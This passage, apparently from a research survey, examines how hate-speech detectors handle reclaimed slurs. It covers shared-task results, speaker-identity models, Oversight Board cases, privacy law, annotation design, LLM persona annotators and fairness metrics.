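A system that never labelled a post "reclaimed" would score between 0.45 and 0.48. The English winner, which combined Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) with a database of reclaimed terms, was therefore not far above that baseline. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) describes a text-only entry that helps show what such scores mean in practice. Its published rates imply that it found only 19 of the 59 reclaimed posts in the English test and wrongly labelled 45 others as reclaimed. In Spanish it found 77 of 88 but wrongly labelled 132 others as reclaimed.

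Of the 22 runs that teams submitted both with and without profiles, 14 scored lower with them. The largest gain from adding profiles was 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15. Some teams blamed biographies such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which add no relevant information and make the clues in the post harder for a model to detect.

This is surprising, given how much annotators' judgements change with the assumed speaker, but the competition was a weak test of whether identity matters. Ferrando and colleagues say that a biography can help annotators, but they don't say whether their own annotators saw biographies. If the annotators read only the posts, their labels could not depend on the profiles, so a profile could do little to help predict those labels.

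Every Italian test post that spelled one Italian equivalent of the f-word with two letters swapped was also labelled reclaimed, so a model could get those right without knowing anything about the author. A post labelled "not reclaimed" is not necessarily hateful. Of the 456 Italian test posts containing "trans", an ordinary descriptive word, 451 were labelled not reclaimed. Part of the task was therefore to tell slurs from neutral vocabulary, for which the author's identity is irrelevant.

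### AIWizards: guessing the author first

Most teams that used profiles joined the biography to the post and left the model to find what mattered. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, made the guess about the author a separate stage:

1. They gave each tweet and its author's biography to DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) and asked whether the author belonged to the LGBT community. The model answered yes for 40% of the Italian examples and 41% of the Spanish ones.
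2. They trained a smaller model, the "user encoder", to reproduce those guesses. It matched DeepSeek's answer 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish.
3. They combined the user encoder with a text model. The Italian text model had already learned from hate-speech data, while the Spanish one was a general model for tweets.

Each of the two models turns the tweet and biography into a list of numbers, and a "gate" mixes the lists:

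h = g × h(text) + (1 − g) × h(user)

The gate g is between 0 and 1 and can differ for each number in the list and each post. Where g is 0.8, four fifths of the combined value comes from the text model. A final layer uses h to classify the slur as reclaimed or not. Tedeschini and Fasulo first trained the gate and the final layer with both models fixed, then trained everything together.

The extra stage didn't help. In the researchers' own tests, averaged over five runs, the system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a single BERT-like model. They call the two statistically equivalent because the differences were not significant, but five runs are too few to rule out a small loss. On the official test, the system scored 0.856 in Italian, four points below the organisers' baseline, and 0.695 in Spanish, close to the Spanish baseline.

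The single model also read the biographies, so the comparison tests whether guessing membership explicitly helps, not whether the biographies do. Nobody asked the users who they were, so the 75% measures agreement with DeepSeek rather than accuracy. Joint training may then have changed the user encoder so much that it no longer represented membership. Keeping the encoder fixed gave worse results.

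In one worrying error, the system classified a tweet as reclaimed use of a slur for gay men and lesbians, although its writer hoped that the coronavirus would "clean up" among them. Tedeschini and Fasulo suspect that either the training data had too few hostile uses of certain words or signals about the user outweighed the plain hostility of the text, but they could not tell which.

### What Meta's rule asks for

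Meta's exception for slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way" depends on the speaker's intention, so a platform could in principle apply it without knowing which group the speaker belongs to. The Oversight Board's decisions give some idea of how well this works. The Board is an independent body that Meta funds through a trust, and it can order the company to restore posts.

Better information about the speaker would have done little to help in the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* case, because the moderators already had it. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of words used against effeminate men, with a caption saying that it wanted to reclaim them. Five moderators fluent in Arabic reviewed the post, and three decided against it. Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the removal. The company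 could not explain the mistakes, since moderators don't record their reasons.

More often, moderators see too little. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* concerns a poem that an Instagram user posted across eight images in January 2025. Meta's software flagged the second image for two slurs, and the reviewer saw only that image. Meta told the Board that it does not ask reviewers to infer intent, because guessing can introduce bias, but that they may consider intent that is obvious from the post. Its example was a user writing "I denounce the use of" a slur. The Board replied that people rarely write like this, and that intent can be clear from a whole post even if the user never states it.

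The errors have continued. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts from 2025 that Meta restored after the Board asked about them. In two, a drag queen in Greece and a Turkish speaker in Berlin had applied equivalents of the f-slur to themselves. The speaker's identity mattered less in some of the others. Meta restored an Ecuadorian's comment to a friend because "cholo" is often affectionate in Ecuador, and an Indian video about a Dalit revolutionary because the caption showed that the caste name was part of the history. A system with data on every author's identity but not on these local uses could still have removed both posts.

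The Board picks its cases from users' appeals, so the cases show that Meta repeats a certain kind of mistake, but not how often. In 2024 the Board asked Meta for accuracy figures comparable across languages, and by June 2026 Meta had not shared them.

*Reclaimed Words and a Meta Oversight Board Decision Reveal Problems* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, discusses another such case, in which a drag performer had used a form of the f-slur about themselves. It suggests that Meta consider allowing all hate speech that the US Constitution protects, because no moderator, human or automated, can always determine intent. This would end wrongful removals of reclaimed slurs, but it would also leave up most of the abuse that Meta's hate-speech rule exists to stop.

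### The case for using identity

A detector that ignores the speaker will misjudge some reclaimed slurs, and many of its mistakes fall on the people hate-speech rules are meant to protect. The wide gap between insiders and outsiders in QueerReclaimLex suggests that there could be many of these mistakes. They can also be harmful because, as the Oversight Board points out, social media is often one of the few places where LGBTQ+ people can speak freely in countries that punish them for expressing themselves.

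Even a rough guess at the speaker's identity could prevent many of these removals. In an invented set of 1,000 posts containing the same slur, members of the group wrote 400, of which 360 are harmless, and outsiders wrote 600, of which 120 are harmless. A detector that flags every slur removes all 480 harmless posts. If the platform guesses membership correctly 75% of the time and leaves up every post by someone it takes for a member, wrongful removals fall to 180. But 150 harmful posts now stay up, 120 of them by outsiders mistaken for members.

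Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm an abusive post does compared with a wrongful removal. A platform could improve the tradeoff by using its guess about the speaker's identity only when the text is ambiguous. It would not need the guess for the tweet about the coronavirus, which should be removed whoever wrote it.

### When the guess is wrong

Anyone can put a rainbow flag in their biography, and some abusers would do so if it allowed them to use slurs. The best reply is to treat membership as evidence about what a post means, never as an exemption. Annotators in *IYKYK* would still have reported many posts even assuming an insider wrote them. Under that rule, a false claim of membership would help an abuser only with posts that could pass for friendly, which are probably not the worst ones. Some abuse would still get through, and a platform that tried to verify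 claims would have to investigate people's private lives.

Other people do not mention their identity in their biographies. In one Spanish tweet that annotators labelled as reclaimed, a user applies a slur to themselves, saying they woke up more of one than usual, but their biography gives only a profession and a city in Colombia. People who have not come out, or who live where being gay is a crime, have good reason to leave their identity out. Defenders of using identity can reply that such people would be no worse off than now, because the detector would use only the text.

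That is true only if developers design the detector to make it so. Suppose 40% of the people who use a slur are members of the group, and that 75% of members but only 10% of outsiders give some sign of membership. An author who gives no sign then has a 16% chance of being a member, down from 40%. A classifier trained on such data would learn to treat the lack of a sign as evidence that the author is an outsider, and would flag more posts by members who give none. To prevent this, developers would have to make the detector treat a missing identity as unknown, and then check that it does not remove harmless posts by undisclosed members more often than before.

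Guesses can also rest on stereotypes. The AIWizards prompt told DeepSeek to consider the user's way of writing and anything else it found relevant. Its only worked example, answered "yes", described a user who said she was pansexual and liked two Korean pop groups. A model could use either clue. A gay man who writes like a stereotypical straight man would then lose the protection, and a straight fan of Korean pop might gain it.

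Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the danger and reply that they used the guesses only to train a model, without reporting anything about individual users. This is a fair defence of an experiment, but a platform that ran the system would still be treating individual users differently based on such clues. A stronger reply is to count only what people explicitly say about themselves. That would remove most of the stereotyping, but it would leave more members unrecognised, so answering the objection about stereotypes strengthens the objection about silence.

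### Members who reject the word

Knowing that an author is gay does not show whether other gay people accept the word. Members of a community disagree about the slurs used against them, as the low agreement in *IYKYK* suggests. Organisations that the Oversight Board consulted for its decision on the Arabic words warned that some audiences may still hear a word as a slur whatever the speaker intends. A platform that exempts community members could seem to side with those who reclaim the word against those whom it still hurts.

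The best answer is that leaving a post up does not endorse it. People who dislike a word can mute it or unfollow the speaker, whereas removal hides the post from everyone, including readers who welcome it. When a community is divided over a word, muting or unfollowing therefore seems better than removal. This answer is weaker when the speaker aims the word at a particular person, who cannot avoid it as easily. A platform would therefore need to consider the target as well as the speaker, as the annotators of QueerReclaimLex did.

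### Privacy and the law

A list of users who are probably gay is dangerous even if a platform makes it for their benefit. A government could demand it, a hacker could steal it, and an employee could misuse it.

Detectors can hold information about who wrote a text even when nobody intends them to. In *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) trained BERT for hate-speech detection (HSD) on Reddit comments and on tweets. They then tried to predict from the detector's numerical representation of each text which of a fixed set of frequent posters had written it. Among 25 Reddit users, the prediction was right 40% of the time, compared with 8% for always naming the most frequent poster. Among ten Twitter users, the figures were 88% and 53%.

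Most of this effect was present before the training on hate speech. The same test on BERT before that training gave 41% for the Reddit users and 84% for the Twitter users, so the training raised only the Twitter figure, and only slightly. People's writing contains clues to who they are, and a general language model already represents many of these clues. The Twitter data is also unusual because three users wrote 97% of the tweets.

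Meisenbacher and colleagues also report that the detectors' false positive rates varied between authors, which might mean that a detector had learned to associate certain writers with hate speech. But the test for the 25 Reddit users had only about six harmless comments per author, and with so few, chance alone would produce about as much variation. The researchers did not test whether the representations reveal sexual orientation or ethnicity, the traits that would matter most to a platform that wanted to protect reclaimed slurs.

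The proposed remedy, AgnoSpeech, deletes direct identifiers such as names, then keeps only the 60% of words that matter most to a hate-speech model. At this stage, the faster version cut the identification rate for the 25 Reddit users from 40% to 17% without reducing the detector's F1. On Twitter, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.79, but a further step that puts some deleted words back at random recovered much of that loss. The method is particularly risky for reclaimed slurs. If the model gives no weight to "as a gay man", AgnoSpeech may delete the speaker's explanation and keep the slur.

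Data protection law makes these guesses harder to justify, though it does not forbid them outright. In the United Kingdom, the regulator's list of "special category" data, as quoted in Muffett's *Content Moderation and Data Protection*, includes information about race, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Inside Global Tech's *ICO Releases Guidance on Content Moderation and Data Protection* (2024) explains that a company using such data in moderation must meet a specific legal condition as well as have an ordinary lawful basis. The person's explicit consent is one such condition.

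Whether a guess counts as special category data depends on its purpose. Bird & Bird's *The ICO publishes long awaited content moderation guidance* says that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) includes anything a company intentionally infers from a post, but not what a moderator might surmise without aiming to infer it or intending to treat people differently because of it. The law firm adds that the EU interprets the category more broadly. A platform that asked a language model whether each user was gay, and moderated accordingly, would be making an intentional inference and would need a legal condition for processing the data.

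Defenders of using identity also have a legal argument. The ICO's *Content moderation and data protection* (2024) recommends that companies make their moderation accurate and unbiased, and regularly check it for discriminatory outcomes. A company that ignores identity and keeps removing queer users' harmless posts may not be following that advice. The guidance does not settle the conflict, because the ICO left the profiling of users' characteristics to later guidance.

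The best reply to the privacy objection is to ask users for context instead of guessing their identity. Meta now lets users add context when they appeal. The Oversight Board considers this a partial response to its recommendation that users be able to say that an exception applies. Since Meta's exception depends on how someone used a word, a user could write "I was quoting an insult" or "this is an affectionate greeting" without revealing their sexuality. But users can appeal only after Meta has removed the post, and appeals help only those who know they can appeal and make the effort to do so.

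## How to collect labels that record who speaks and who judges

An appeal lets speakers give their side only after a detector has made a mistake. Developers can act earlier, when they collect the labels used to train the detector. They decide then what to tell annotators about the speaker and what to record about the annotators for later researchers.

### The speaker whom annotators imagine

Most annotators see a post without its author, but many will imagine who wrote it. Choosing not to state the speaker therefore produces labels that depend on unrecorded guesses.

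Suppose annotators think the author is in-group with probability q. They would label a share h_in of the posts harmful if they knew that insiders wrote them, and a share h_out if they knew that outsiders did. The expected rate of harmful labels is

rate = q · h_in + (1 − q) · h_out

In QueerReclaimLex, the two rates were 15.5% and 82.4%. If q rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the share of posts that annotators label harmful falls from about 69% to about 29%, even though the posts and everyone's standards stay the same.

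This illustration assumes that annotators average the two judgements in this way, which they may not do. If they all assumed the more likely author instead, the rates would be 82.4% and 15.5%, an even wider gap.

Annotators can also differ in their guesses about who wrote a post. A gay annotator who recognises an in-joke may take the author to be gay, while a straight annotator never considers it. The two will disagree even if they would treat any known author identically, and a dataset that records only their sexuality will make this look like a difference in tolerance. Researchers can check by asking about the same sample of posts with no stated author, with an in-group author and with an out-group author. If the rate with no stated author were 50%, the formula would give q = (82.4 − 50) / (82.4 − 15.5), or about 0.48.

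### What to show annotators and what to ask them

One way to reduce guessing about who is speaking is to show annotators the author's biography or the earlier conversation. But this context takes extra time to read, reveals personal information about the author to strangers, and can produce labels that a detector has no way to learn. If annotators label a post as not hateful because the author's profile includes the word "lesbian", but the detector reads only the post, its training data can contain the same words with contradictory labels. A dataset should therefore record exactly what annotators saw.

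Context can also let in prejudice, which researchers can catch by mixing in control posts whose meaning doesn't depend on the speaker.

Paired questions work even when the author is unknown. Annotators say whether a post would be harmful if a member of the group it discusses wrote it, and whether it would be harmful if anyone else did. Researchers have often left out the speaker's identity even when they knew it mattered. The hate-speech experts consulted for *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* sorted the elements of hate speech into eight categories, including the speaker's characteristics, but none of the project's 39 rating items is about the speaker's group. Several do require annotators to infer the writer's thoughts or feelings, such as whether the writer "probably fears women".

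Paired questions double the work, though a developer can save money by using them only for posts that contain slurs or mention a group. The wording should be specific, since "a gay man" is clearer than "an in-group member". Annotators also need a way to say that they can't imagine a given author writing the post.

Annotators who see both versions of a question together can also tell that their answers are supposed to differ. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly assigning some annotators to see both versions and others to see only one. If the gap between speakers is much larger among annotators who saw both, showing both versions has created part of that gap.

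### Whom to recruit, and how many

Members of a targeted group can notice insinuations and friendly uses that others miss. They are also harder to recruit, and the job consists of reading abuse aimed at them. Nor can one or two members speak for the rest. If a share p of a group would object to a post, an estimate from n randomly chosen members has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a group is evenly divided over whether a post is hateful, the standard error of the estimated share who find it hateful is 29 percentage points with three annotators, 16 with ten and 7 with fifty. A project that can collect 3,000 judgements could get three on each of 1,000 posts or fifty on each of 60. The first option is more useful for training a detector because it covers more language, but only the second measures a community's opinion of a particular post with much precision.

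Researchers can check whether a pool is too small by splitting each group's annotators at random into two halves. If the halves differ from each other as much as the groups do, researchers have no good reason to attribute the difference between groups to identity.

Diverse recruitment may also do little for a detector unless the dataset is large. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, split the Berkeley data randomly into training and test sets 1,400 times. Each time, they compared a classifier given only the comment with one also given the annotator's demographics. The demographics helped more when there were more training comments (correlation 0.24), when annotators disagreed less about the training comments (−0.32) and when they disagreed more about the test comments (0.26). These correlations are weak, but they make sense, because a classifier needs fairly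 consistent examples to learn how a group labels, and what it learns is useful only for comments on which people differ.

### Instructions that contain the answer

If the guidelines specify how to judge insiders and outsiders, annotators cannot reveal their own views on the question. The definition of harm behind QueerReclaimLex largely specified this. A platform with a written policy may want such guidelines, since its detector has to enforce the policy and a firm rule usually makes labels more consistent. But the resulting labels are poor evidence of a community's opinion.

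Showing annotators a short definition can influence their opinions without giving them a common standard. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* reports that when Ross and colleagues showed annotators Twitter's definition of hateful conduct, the annotators partly aligned their own opinions with it, but agreement was still very low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29).

A reasonable compromise is to ask annotators both whether they personally think the post is harmful and whether it breaks the rule. They should answer the personal question before reading the rule. Asking both requires one more answer per post. If the two answers are nearly always the same, the rule may match what annotators think, or they may have worked out what the researcher wants. Asking a separate group only the personal question would show which explanation is right.

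### Which records to keep

Storing each annotator's label takes almost no extra work, and it allows comparisons between groups of annotators that are impossible if only the majority vote is kept. Using *Variationist*, researchers found that the word "gay" is more closely tied to hateful labels in the Berkeley data when the annotator is straight than when the annotator is gay or bisexual. They suggest that some straight annotators may use the word as a shortcut for spotting hate speech.

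The "unclear" answers are also worth keeping. When Cai and Zafarani removed them from the Berkeley data, the median disagreement over a comment fell to 7.7% of its former level. Much of the disagreement is apparently about whether a comment is borderline, and annotators can't record that if they have to answer yes or no.

Labels are more useful when the dataset records who gave them. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists what datasets record about their annotators. ArMIS, an Arabic dataset on misogyny, records only gender and religious beliefs. IndoToxic2024, an Indonesian one, records ethnicity, religion, disability, LGBTQ+ identity, job status and presidential vote, among other things. *Annotators with Attitudes* adds racial attitudes and beliefs about free speech, which predicted labels better than race did. For slurs, it would also help to record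 whether annotators use the word themselves and who they thought the speaker was.

Recording annotators' traits puts their privacy at risk. Someone who knows an annotator's ethnicity, religion, disability and how they vote may be able to identify them, and then read their opinion of every post they labelled. Before releasing the data, researchers should count how many annotators share each combination of traits. If only one or two share a combination, researchers can merge categories or withhold the details.

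### Majority votes, distributions and juries

Suppose nine people label a post that contains the n-word. All three Black annotators say it is harmless, and five of the other six say it is hateful. There are several ways to turn these nine labels into something a detector can learn.

| Method | Result for this post |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Hateful, by five to four |
| Label distribution | 56% hateful, 44% harmless |
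| One output per annotator | Nine separate verdicts |
| Jury with half its seats for Black annotators | 42% hateful on average, so harmless |

A majority vote is simple and gives a platform the single decision it needs, but here that decision depends on how many Black annotators happened to be in the pool. A label distribution shows that annotators disagreed about the post, but not that all the Black annotators gave it the same label. A model with one output per annotator keeps that information, but it has to learn how each person labels, often from only about 20 posts per person in large crowdsourced datasets.

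Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, deal with the shortage by borrowing a technique from film recommendations. A streaming service can predict your opinion of a film from your own ratings and those of similar viewers. Jury learning predicts an annotator's opinion of a post in much the same way:

1. The researchers start with individual labels. They used the dataset by Kumar and colleagues, in which five people rated each of 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
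2. They train a model on three kinds of information: the comment's text, the annotator's demographic groups and the individual annotator. The groups help when someone has labelled little, and the individual part captures how that person differs from the groups.
3. A moderator fills twelve jury seats by description, for example six women and six men, or four Black jurors.
4. The system draws 100 juries of real annotators who fit the description, and predicts how each juror would rate a new comment.
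5. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict. It also shows how many juries would have decided differently.

On comments new to the model, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. For Black annotators, the errors were 0.65 and 1.12. The ordinary classifier gives one answer per comment, so it was bound to do worse at predicting the ratings of people who disagree. A version given annotators' demographic groups but not their identities is a more informative comparison. Its error was 0.81, so less than a third of the overall improvement came from demographics and the rest from information about the individual.

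The comments in this test were new, but the model had already learned the annotators' habits, which matters for predicting the opinions of people outside the dataset. Cai and Zafarani tested a different model on Berkeley annotators who were not in its training data. It used demographics to adjust a text classifier, mainly when the classifier's confidence was low. AUC rose only from 0.871 to 0.874, but on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings it rose from 0.716 to 0.757.

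Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original pool, and changed about 14% of decisions, mostly on contentious comments. The experiment doesn't show that the new decisions were better, because it had no independent standard to judge them by, and a moderator could just as easily pick a jury of racists. But the method does make somebody choose whose opinion counts, and lets others inspect that choice.

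Averaging can also let a minority of jurors decide the label. The researchers treated an average of 1 or more as toxic, so three jurors who rate a comment 4 can outvote nine who rate it 0. Whether that is desirable depends on who the three are, and a platform should decide deliberately whether to allow it.

Jury learning still doesn't account for the speaker. A jury of Black annotators who labelled anonymous posts had to guess who wrote them, and the model learns their guesses along with their opinions. The stated speaker could easily be added as a fourth input, but only if the annotators had given speaker-conditional labels.

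### Language models in place of annotators

Recruiting fifty members of a small community is slow and expensive, so some researchers try persona prompting, telling a language model to answer as a person with a given identity. The evidence so far is mostly discouraging.

Giorgi and colleagues gave the language model Solar (2023) the demographics of each annotator in the Berkeley data as a persona and had it relabel the comments that annotator had labelled. Significant differences between groups were far rarer among the personas than among the humans. In 36 pairings of annotator trait and target, both showed a significant difference. The correlation between the two sets of differences was −0.105, so a persona's leaning was almost useless for predicting the real group's. The model did reproduce some human differences, such as men labelling posts about gay people more harshly. But Solar was the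 most responsive to personas of the four models tested, and the others (Llama 3, Phi-3 and Starling, all from 2023 or 2024) gave similarly poor correlations.

*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) also reports that when LLMs are prompted with personas, their labels tend towards the aggregate view, even when the prompt asks for a subjective one.

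It is less clear whether personas make a model more accurate. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports that personas improved hate-speech classification, although the models still over-flagged and the personas didn't match the real groups. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, also conclude in favour of personas, but their results are less favourable than their conclusion suggests. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) label 1,200 statements about six minorities. A "shallow" persona was a short instruction such as "You are Muslim and a data annotator". A "deep" persona was a character sketch the model wrote after searching Wikipedia for terms related to the statement. The table gives F1 scores.

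| Target | Shallow, in-group | Shallow, out-group | No persona | Deep, in-group | Deep, out-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Mexicans | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Muslims | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Jews | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Women | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

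The model did better without a persona than with either shallow persona for all six targets, contrary to the text's claim that results without a persona typically fall between those of the in-group and out-group personas. Deep in-group personas did better than no persona for four targets, but the white persona did even better for Black people and Mexicans. With GPT-4.1 mini (2025), the out-group persona was narrowly ahead for Mexicans and Jews.

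The deep personas' advantage may have little to do with identity. For a statement that people born abroad should not live in the United States, one of the Wikipedia searches was "Xenophobia", which would give the model a strong hint about the label. Giving the model the same articles without a persona would show how much the persona adds. Because the correct answers came from ordinary crowdworkers, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a Muslim persona judges as Muslims do.

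In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) compared personas with real groups, using the Berkeley data. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the majority verdicts of two groups, such as men and women, agreed, and whether two personas agreed to the same extent. They also tried a "vicarious" prompt, which asks a persona to predict the other group's verdict: "You are a man. Would women consider the following comment to be hate speech?" The models were Llama 3.1 8B (2024), Nemo 12B (2024) and Qwen 3 14B (2025).

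| Groups compared | Humans | Llama | Nemo | Qwen | Llama, vicarious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

Nemo's personas agree with each other about as much as the human groups do, except on politics, and the researchers suggest that Nemo may be the best calibrated option for preserving differences between groups. But two personas can agree with each other while both are wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, the Nemo personas' agreement with the actual verdicts of the opposite group lies between −0.10 and −0.02, no better than chance. Without a persona, Nemo agreed moderately with the human majority, at 0.53 to 0.71, though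 on a smaller set of comments. Either the persona instruction made Nemo's labels much worse or something went wrong in processing its answers, and the persona labels are unusable in either case.

The vicarious prompt did bring Llama's verdicts closer to people's. With a woman's persona, Llama's agreement with men's verdicts was 0.03 when it gave the persona's own verdict and 0.43 when it predicted theirs. This gain may only reverse a loss caused by the persona, because Llama without one scored between 0.50 and 0.73, though again on different comments. Piot and Parapar also warn that agreement above the human level, such as the 0.86 for men and women, may mean that the model understates real differences.

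Their test of in-group sensitivity is harder to interpret. It measures whether a group agrees more with outsiders when a comment targets the group. Members who notice hate that outsiders miss would agree with outsiders less, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean greater sensitivity. On this measure, about four of a model's eight personas would move in the same direction as the real groups by chance. Six of Llama's did, along with five of Qwen's and four of Nemo's.

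A larger study found that personas can most worsen the match between a model's ratings and those of the groups researchers most want to hear from. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 versions of Llama 3.1 (2024), Gemma 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3 (all 2025). They compared the probabilities each model gave to five possible ratings with the ratings real groups gave. With no persona, the models came closest to white and college-educated annotators. Telling the instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use, to judge offensiveness as a Black person reduced their similarity to Black annotators by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is like shifting 30% of the probability one rating in the wrong direction. For Black women, the drop was 0.087.

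The researchers blame stereotypes. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the Black persona raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated almost exactly at the average, yet the female persona raised ratings by 0.039. Exaggeration can't fully explain the Black persona's results, though. A model that started at the human average and rose by 0.080 would end up 0.028 above Black annotators' ratings, closer than the 0.052 gap it started with. The models must also have started too high or spread their ratings differently from people.

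*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for using models. It asked models, including GPT-OSS 120B (2025), what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with the verdicts of at least 50 members of that group. One answer from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own verdicts. It was also more accurate than a single person's guess about the group, even when that person belonged to it.

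This is less surprising than it sounds, because one person's yes or no is a very noisy measure of what a group thinks. An estimate from four people drawn from an evenly divided group would typically miss the true share by 25 percentage points. Asking more people reduces that error, whereas asking the same model again mostly repeats its bias. Amin and colleagues say that humans remain indispensable for intersectional and rare groups, and they found that humans were better at detecting how one group differs from another.

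The result can be consistent with the failures of personas, because estimating what share of women would object is a different task from pretending to be a woman, and models seem to do it better. But neither that study nor the persona experiments stated who wrote the comments. For now, a developer could use such estimates to choose which posts to send to human annotators, by asking the model how a group would judge each post if an insider had written it and if an outsider had. Poor selections would waste some of the annotation budget but wouldn't put false labels into the dataset. Having people label a random sample of the remaining posts would show what the model had missed.

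## How to test a detector when the right answer depends on the speaker

Once annotators have labelled each text for two possible speakers, a developer can score a detector against both sets of labels. Most published fairness tests instead compare posts that mention different groups. A detector can pass those tests while flagging most of the harmless posts that one group of speakers writes.

### One hundred texts and two speakers

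This example uses invented numbers, but the proportions resemble those in QueerReclaimLex. Annotators judge 100 texts containing slurs twice, once assuming an in-group speaker and once assuming an out-group speaker. A speaker-blind detector, which gets only the text, flags 70 of the texts.

| Texts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful from any speaker | 16 | 15 |
| Harmful only from out-group speakers | 66 | 47 |
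| Harmless from both | 18 | 8 |

Each text makes two text-speaker pairs, so the test has 200 pairs. The detector gives both speakers the same answer, but its error rates for them are very different. (The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that a detector misses.)

| | In-group speaker | Out-group speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 16 | 82 |
| Harmless texts | 84 | 18 |
| False positive rate | 55/84 = 65% | 8/18 = 44% |
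| False negative rate | 1/16 = 6% | 20/82 = 24% |
| Precision | 15/70 = 21% | 62/70 = 89% |

If insiders wrote these texts, nearly four in five flags would be mistakes. If outsiders wrote them, about one in nine would be.

### Gaps in error rates

The simplest fairness measure is the difference between two groups' false positive rates, here 21 percentage points. When there are more than two groups, researchers often add up each group's distance from the overall rate:

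FPED = Σ |false positive rate of group d − overall false positive rate|

FPED stands for false positive equality difference, and FNED is the same sum for false negative rates. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Risius and colleagues, 2024) divides both sums by the number of groups. That would cut the example's FPED from 21 points to 10.5, so readers need to check the formula before comparing scores from two papers.

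Chen and colleagues also combine the two normalised gaps into one score by taking their harmonic mean. This is a poor choice when lower scores are better, because the smaller gap dominates the result. A detector with gaps of 20 points and 1 point would score 1.9, which looks nearly fair.

These formulas work for any groups. Like most researchers, Chen and colleagues group posts by whom they discuss, and treat bias against authors as a separate problem. *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020) is one of the few papers to test for bias against authors. It combines seven Twitter datasets in five languages and estimates authors' age, race and gender from profile photos, and their country from profile locations. The estimates don't use the tweets, so the groups don't depend on the words that the detectors judge.

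On the English tweets, the most accurate classifier tested had a false positive equality difference (FPED) of about 12 points for age and 6 each for race and gender. BERT's FPED was about 1 point for each of the three, but its AUC was only 0.58, so it could barely tell hateful tweets from harmless ones.

The race result is hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues compared white authors with everyone else. Within that second group, a high false positive rate for Black authors and a low one for Asian authors could cancel out. They also found that the n-word and b-word predicted white authors, the reverse of what Davidson and colleagues found when they inferred race from dialect. The datasets overlap only partly, but at least one of the methods may have assigned many people the wrong race.

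A test that compares speakers also needs labels that take account of who is speaking. In the invented example, suppose annotators saw no author and judged every text as if an outsider had written it. Only 18 texts would then count as harmless, whoever wrote them, and the measured false positive rate would be 44% for both groups. The results would show no gap between the groups and would miss 47 wrongful flags on insiders' posts.

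Even with the right labels, a detector can close the gap in false positive rates without making fewer mistakes. If it flagged 29 of the 66 disputed texts instead of 47, both rates would be 44%. But it would miss 46% of the harmful texts by outsiders, up from 24%, and still make 84 errors in total.

### Measures that need no threshold

A gap in false positive rates between groups depends on the threshold for flagging, and a different threshold may widen or reverse it. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore proposed measures based on AUC, which needs no threshold because it depends only on how the detector ranks the texts. They calculate three AUCs for each group, varying whether the harmful and harmless texts come from that group or from the rest of the data.

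| Measure | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | From the group | From the group | Confusion within the group |
| BPSN AUC | From everyone else | From the group | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC | From the group | From everyone else | Missed harm from the group |

The initials stand for "background positive, subgroup negative" and the reverse, where "positive" means harmful.

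A detector may score one group slightly higher without putting any text in the wrong order, and all three AUCs would then be perfect. To detect such a shift, Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap (AEG):

AEG = ½ − P(a harmful text from everyone else scores higher than a harmful text from the group)

It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means that neither side tends to score higher. They calculate a second version for harmless texts.

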